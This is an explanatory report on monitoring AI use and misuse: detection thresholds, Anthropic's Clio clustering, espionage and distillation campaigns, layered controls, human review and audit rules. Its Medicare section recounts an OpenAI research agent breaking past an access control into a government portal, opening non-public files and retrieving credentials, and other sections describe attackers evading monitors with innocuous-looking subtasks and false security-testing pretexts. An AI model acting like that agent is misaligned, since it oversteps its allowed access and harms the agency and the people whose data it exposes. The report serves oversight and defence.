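| Product recall | 140 | 40 | 64 | Yes |
| Day 100 of slow copying | 140 | about 125 | about 160 | No |

By day 100, the thief has made about 5,050 extra requests. The threshold has risen too, because the baseline now includes the thief's earlier requests. Random variation would probably set off about one alert in that time, which would be easy to dismiss.

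If the software had kept the original threshold of 64, it would have caught the thief within about 25 days, but it would also have flagged every customer whose business grew. A better measure for this company might be how many different customers' orders an account looks up, since an honest shop has little reason to look up anyone else's.

Even a strict threshold produces many false alerts when there are many accounts. If daily requests follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of ordinary days exceed the threshold by chance, or about 135 false alerts a day for 100,000 accounts. Real use is more uneven than a bell curve, so the true number would probably be higher.

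Anthropic reports that an attacker used one stolen API key (a password that lets software connect to the model) for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

### How Clio groups conversations

People can ask for the same thing in very different words, which makes patterns across accounts hard to find. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, gave the first detailed public account of a monitoring system that tackles this. Clio, which Anthropic built, works as follows:

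1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It chooses some starting points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
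4. The software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
5. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
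7. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so the support company could process its million monthly conversations for about $490. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee privacy, and the researchers warn that failures at different stages could be correlated.

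Anthropic applies Clio's full set of protections only when it studies general patterns of use. When it looks for abuse, it skips steps 4 and 6, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Clio could hardly help to stop abusers if staff couldn't identify their accounts, but this means that descriptions of the system as anonymous don't apply to this use.

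In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and banned them. Anthropic said it did not use Clio's groups to ban anyone automatically.

Clio also showed that Anthropic's existing classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But Clio can't reliably find a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a group.

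### Additions since 2024

Anthropic seems to have extended Clio instead of replacing it. Its user guide, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, presents Clio as one example of how the company analyses use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described newer classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" of suspicious traffic, and tools that look for coordination across many accounts.

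By September, Anthropic was also using metadata to find accounts connected to proxy services, which resell access to Claude and hide who is using it. It now tries to link such accounts to one organisation before acting, because banning them one at a time achieves little. These newer methods focus on who is behind the accounts, whereas Clio groups conversations by topic.

### A spying campaign and its alarm

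In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the attackers' software broke each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

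Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations a second, a rate no human could match. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

The attackers had already succeeded against a handful of targets by the time the campaign ended. Anthropic doesn't disclose which measure triggered the alert or what the threshold was. Keeping the threshold secret is reasonable, since an attacker who knew it could stay just below it, as the thief in the kitchen shop's account did. Anthropic also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took or judge how well the monitoring worked. The start date would be much less useful to attackers than the threshold.

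### Mass copying of a model's answers

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A competitor can use another company's model this way without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

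That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The campaigns stood out because of patterns across accounts. Many accounts sent variations of the same prompts, all aimed at a few valuable skills such as coding. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but doesn't say how long any of the three campaigns had been active before it noticed them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

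Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times the February total. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Detection alone therefore didn't stop the copying, and the totals don't show how much of it Anthropic noticed at the time.

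These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors. The company says it has high confidence in them, based on evidence such as network addresses and request metadata, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

### The Medicare portal breach

Detection can also be slow when a developer monitors its own agents. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal agent to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to set out the timeline.

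| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

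The breach happened between about four and five in the morning, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The Australian prime minister also gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

OpenAI discovered the breach only after the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI also found that its models had accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies, though IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that some of that material was public.

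Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If software had stopped the run at that first attempt to get around an access control, the breach might not have happened. The number of runs is a more likely explanation for the delay than customer privacy, which can't have been a factor in OpenAI's own test.

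Late discovery may also have made it harder to establish what the agent had done. OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords or keys). Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved some, but it still reported no evidence that the model had opened individual medical records. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has since added network restrictions and monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

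### Privacy and wrongly suspended users

Monitoring at this scale means software reads the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. Some business customers avoid this through zero-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. These agreements protect trade secrets and patient records, but they can also hide misuse. Anthropic describes a platform that served virologists in regions where Claude isn't available and used a zero-retention service to conceal its content. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator regained access within days.

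An investigation can also expose people who never chose to use the service. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's investigators therefore saw surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database, and other material that its owners thought they had sent elsewhere. Redaction would have removed some of this, but it often leaves enough detail to identify someone.

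Checking users' identities instead of their content also reduces privacy. Anthropic can now require users to prove who they are if their accounts show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It also argues that advanced biology tools need checks on users and their institutions, because a classifier can't tell whether a scientist redesigning a toxin wants to make a painkiller or a weapon. The case for both kinds of check is fairly strong, but an honest user who lacks the right documents could lose access.

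Because misuse is rare, a detector with even a small false positive rate can flag more honest users than abusers. If the support company suspended every account that crossed its threshold, the kitchen shop would lose access on the day of the recall, when it needed help. Temporarily limiting the number of requests while someone investigated would do less harm.

### How much misuse gets through?

Neither the espionage report nor the February report on copying gives a recall figure or the number of accounts Anthropic suspended by mistake. Counts of banned accounts don't show either figure. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If those were all it caught, it missed about 208 at a recall of 80%, but nearly 9,600 at a recall of 8%.

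The closest thing to a public recall figure comes from Clio. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group where users asked for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. But Tamkin and colleagues treated a model's ratings as the ground truth, and some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable. The figures also date from 2024 and don't cover spying or mass copying.

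A company can estimate the recall of its monitoring by planting test accounts that imitate misuse. If staff at the support company set up 60 accounts, some fast and some slow, and the monitoring catches 45, its estimated recall is 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Publishing that figure would reveal little to attackers. But the test covers only misuse that staff know how to imitate, so it can't measure how often the monitoring would catch other kinds.

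## How are the controls combined, and what must people still do?

No control catches everything, so companies use several together and hope each will catch what the others miss. How well this works depends largely on why the first control failed.

### One account number and four controls

Suppose the support company's account numbers look like AC-4821-3390, and its redaction software searches for that pattern. A few customers came from a smaller firm that the company bought, and they still have numbers like 48/213 390K. One of them types her number into a chat, and the software stores the chat without masking the number. Later, the company gives the assistant its old chats as reference material, and the assistant quotes her number to another customer.

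The other three controls could catch the number or miss it, depending on how the company built them.

| Control | A version that would probably catch it | A version that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Output checking | Strips out spaces and punctuation, then compares each string with a list of real account numbers | Searches for the same pattern as the redaction software |
| Vulnerability testing | Plants invented numbers in both formats and searches the replies for those exact characters | Gives all its invented customers new-style numbers |
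| Usage monitoring | Raises an alert when one account receives many customers' details | Counts account numbers by searching for the same pattern |

Even the better version of usage monitoring would miss a single leak to an honest customer, but it becomes useful if a thief discovers the weakness and exploits it repeatedly. A claim checker could do harm here, because it would find the number in the old chat and mark it as supported.

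The look-up against real account numbers is the best control to combine with the redaction software, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an account number looks like. It would still miss the smaller firm's account numbers if that firm's customers were in a separate database that nobody had connected.

A shared cause of failure limits what extra controls can achieve. Suppose a share *c* of account numbers has a format that every pattern-based control misses, and each control independently misses a share *m* of the rest. The share that gets past *n* such controls is

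*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

If *c* is 1% and *m* is 2%, the results are:

| Pattern-based controls | Numbers that get past all of them | What independent misses would give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| 2 | 1.04% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 0.003% |

The third control has almost no effect. Replacing it with a look-up that misses 10% of numbers in either format would cut the total to about 0.1%, even though the look-up alone is the least accurate of the three.

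Controls can also fail together when one passes its verdict to the next. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence directly. If the redaction software labels the old chat "personal data removed", the output checker may be more likely to approve an answer that quotes from it. The company can avoid this by hiding the label from the checker.

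### Working through a review queue

People must read the reports from controls that report faults instead of blocking them. Suppose the company has grown and its assistant now gives 100,000 answers a day. A checker flags 2% of them, and a person takes three minutes to review each flag. Reviewing all 2,000 flags takes 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the company needs about 17 reviewers every day, including weekends.

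The easiest way to shorten the queue is to raise the threshold for a flag. Suppose 500 of the day's answers contain a real fault.

| Threshold | Flags | Real faults among them | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 450 | 250 hours |
| Medium | 2,000 | 400 | 100 hours |
| High | 500 | 250 | 25 hours |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one takes 75 more hours and finds 150 more faults, or half an hour per extra fault. Moving from medium to low takes three hours per extra fault. The low threshold is worth using only if a typical fault does a lot of harm.

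As before, the company needs a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate what the checker misses. At the medium threshold, the 98,000 unflagged answers contain 100 faults. Reading a random 200 of these answers a day takes ten hours and usually finds no faults. Over 30 days, though, reviewers would read 6,000 answers and find about six faults. That suggests the checker misses between 36 and 213 faults a day, so its recall is between about 65% and 92%. The range is wide, but without the sample the company wouldn't notice if a new kind of fault doubled the number of misses.

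Ranking flags by expected harm helps when there aren't enough reviewers. The expected benefit of reviewing a flag is the chance that it is real multiplied by the harm a real fault would do. A possible leak of personal data with a 10% chance of being real and a cost of £500 is worth £50 to check. A vague sentence with a 60% chance of being a real fault and a cost of £2 is worth £1.20. With only 60 hours of staff time, the company should review the 1,200 flags with the highest values each day and drop the other 800, which would otherwise pile up.

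If nobody ever looks at the low-priority flags, nobody will discover mistakes in the estimates. For example, old-style account numbers labelled "odd formatting" would stay at the bottom of the queue. Reviewers could reduce this risk by spending an hour or two a day on randomly chosen low-priority flags.

Some programmers already let AI set the order in which they review changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found that 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved attention and 13% used it to choose between pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program. The AI that ranks the work is another control that makes errors, and people are unlikely to notice when it puts a serious fault at the bottom of the list.

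### Reviewers make mistakes too

Suppose the company's reviewers recognise 85% of the real faults they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. Of the 2,000 flags at the medium threshold, 400 are real and 1,600 are false. The reviewers stop 340 faulty answers and 80 good ones.

| | Faulty answers stopped, out of 500 | Good answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocks everything it flags | 400 (80%) | 1,600 |
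| Reviewers decide on each flag | 340 (68%) | 80 |

Adding human reviewers lowers recall, because they see only flagged answers and can only confirm the flag or let the answer through, sometimes wrongly. In exchange, far fewer customers lose a good answer. That's a good trade for most questions about kettles, but for leaked account numbers it may be better to block the answer first and let a person release it later.

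The 85% would probably not stay constant, because four out of five flags are false and a tired reviewer can get through them quickly by dismissing them all. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and trust the checker too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. A review of studies of software that advises doctors found that wrong advice led to errors of commission.

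Explanations can make people rely on a system more, although they reduce over-reliance when checking the explanation is much easier than solving the problem alone. Language models may be especially persuasive because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, their advice comes with fluent reasons that make it seem more credible. A reviewer at the support company would therefore be better off seeing the relevant line of the refund policy than a paragraph of the checker's reasoning. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the checker's verdict also reduces over-reliance.

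Whether people can see the checker's verdicts also matters when they audit it. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, people compared 272 randomly chosen results with the verdicts AI judges had recorded, and agreed with 96% of the verdicts. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 60 answers without knowing whether an automated release check had passed them. One agreed with the check on only 66.7% of the answers, and the other on 63.3%.

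The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to hiding the verdicts, and the release check examined structure more than content. For the second result, the published figures imply that one person rejected two of the 20 answers that the check had failed and four of the 40 that it had passed. That is 10% of each group, so the check's verdict did not predict whether this person would reject an answer.

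The company can measure how well its reviewers catch faults in the same way as it measures its software, by mixing known faults into the queue. If each reviewer received five planted faults a day, the company would have 100 results per reviewer after 20 working days, enough to measure a recall of 85% to within about seven percentage points.

### When AI output outgrows human review

The best evidence on how pressure affects reviewers comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that sells a customer support platform. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

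They reached that point in about ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
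| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People also commented on more pull requests, about 65 compared with 39 before, but the total grew faster than they could keep up with.

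He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch. But these measures only count faults in the code that somebody noticed fairly soon. A redaction pattern that misses old account numbers could go unnoticed for a year. The study also covers only one company, which didn't limit its spending on AI tools.

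Elsewhere the pattern looks similar:

- In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 developers surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many AI agents. The rate for ordinary AI-assisted work was typically about eight points lower than for work without AI, but this gap vanished once the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may explain it.

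He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code nobody reads any more. The support company could do the same for its answers. Otherwise the review queue will grow beyond what people can check, and some answers will go unreviewed without anyone having decided which.

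### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight and accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they can "remain aware" of automation bias.

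The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum. Systems must also resist errors and attacks, and the article suggests redundancy as one way to make them robust. As the account number example shows, a second copy of the same control adds very little robustness.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often human overseers are wrong. Its closest requirement covers systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing. Both people could still trust the same wrong match. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many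 people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

Neither article applies yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. An ordinary customer support assistant is probably not high-risk, but the company would need to reassess that if it used the same model to screen job applicants.

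In the United States, NIST's voluntary 2024 generative AI profile also lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks and suggests ways to manage them.

Illinois will require the biggest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this rule to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

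The main terms of the audit are:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist on precautions such as reading them on its premises.
- The report must describe the audit's methods, any important departures from the rules, and how well the company's internal controls work.
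- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The audit checks whether a company has followed the Act, which requires it to follow its own published safety framework. The company writes that framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it could pass with a weak framework. The framework also concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it wouldn't cover a leaked account number.

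### Who checks the company?

Like the database look-up, an outside evaluator can help by not sharing the assumptions that caused the first failure. If one team builds a model, writes its tests and monitors its use, one mistaken belief can cause errors in all three. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also argues that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots".

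In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit.

It is also a good example of the objection. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and redacted confidential information from their report. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

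Financial ties also put pressure on evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund its first "embedded" evaluator, a team from the consulting firm Accenture with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Working unpaid only partly solves the problem, since NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

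In the White House accord of September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the one-page document doesn't say how the reviews should work. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

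OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

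Those terms seem reasonable for a first attempt, but they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and, according to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also criticised the plan. Two believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

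The Illinois rules would fix some of this by banning the kind of financial ties that critics worry about and guaranteeing access. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, even when this year's fee is fixed. Having a regulator choose the auditor would weaken that incentive.

The support company can get much of the benefit more cheaply by hiring a security firm for a week, paying it regardless of what it finds, and asking for a list of everything it couldn't check. The firm should build its own tests from the real customer database, under strict confidentiality, rather than from the company's list of account formats, because a tester who started from that list would probably miss the old numbers too.
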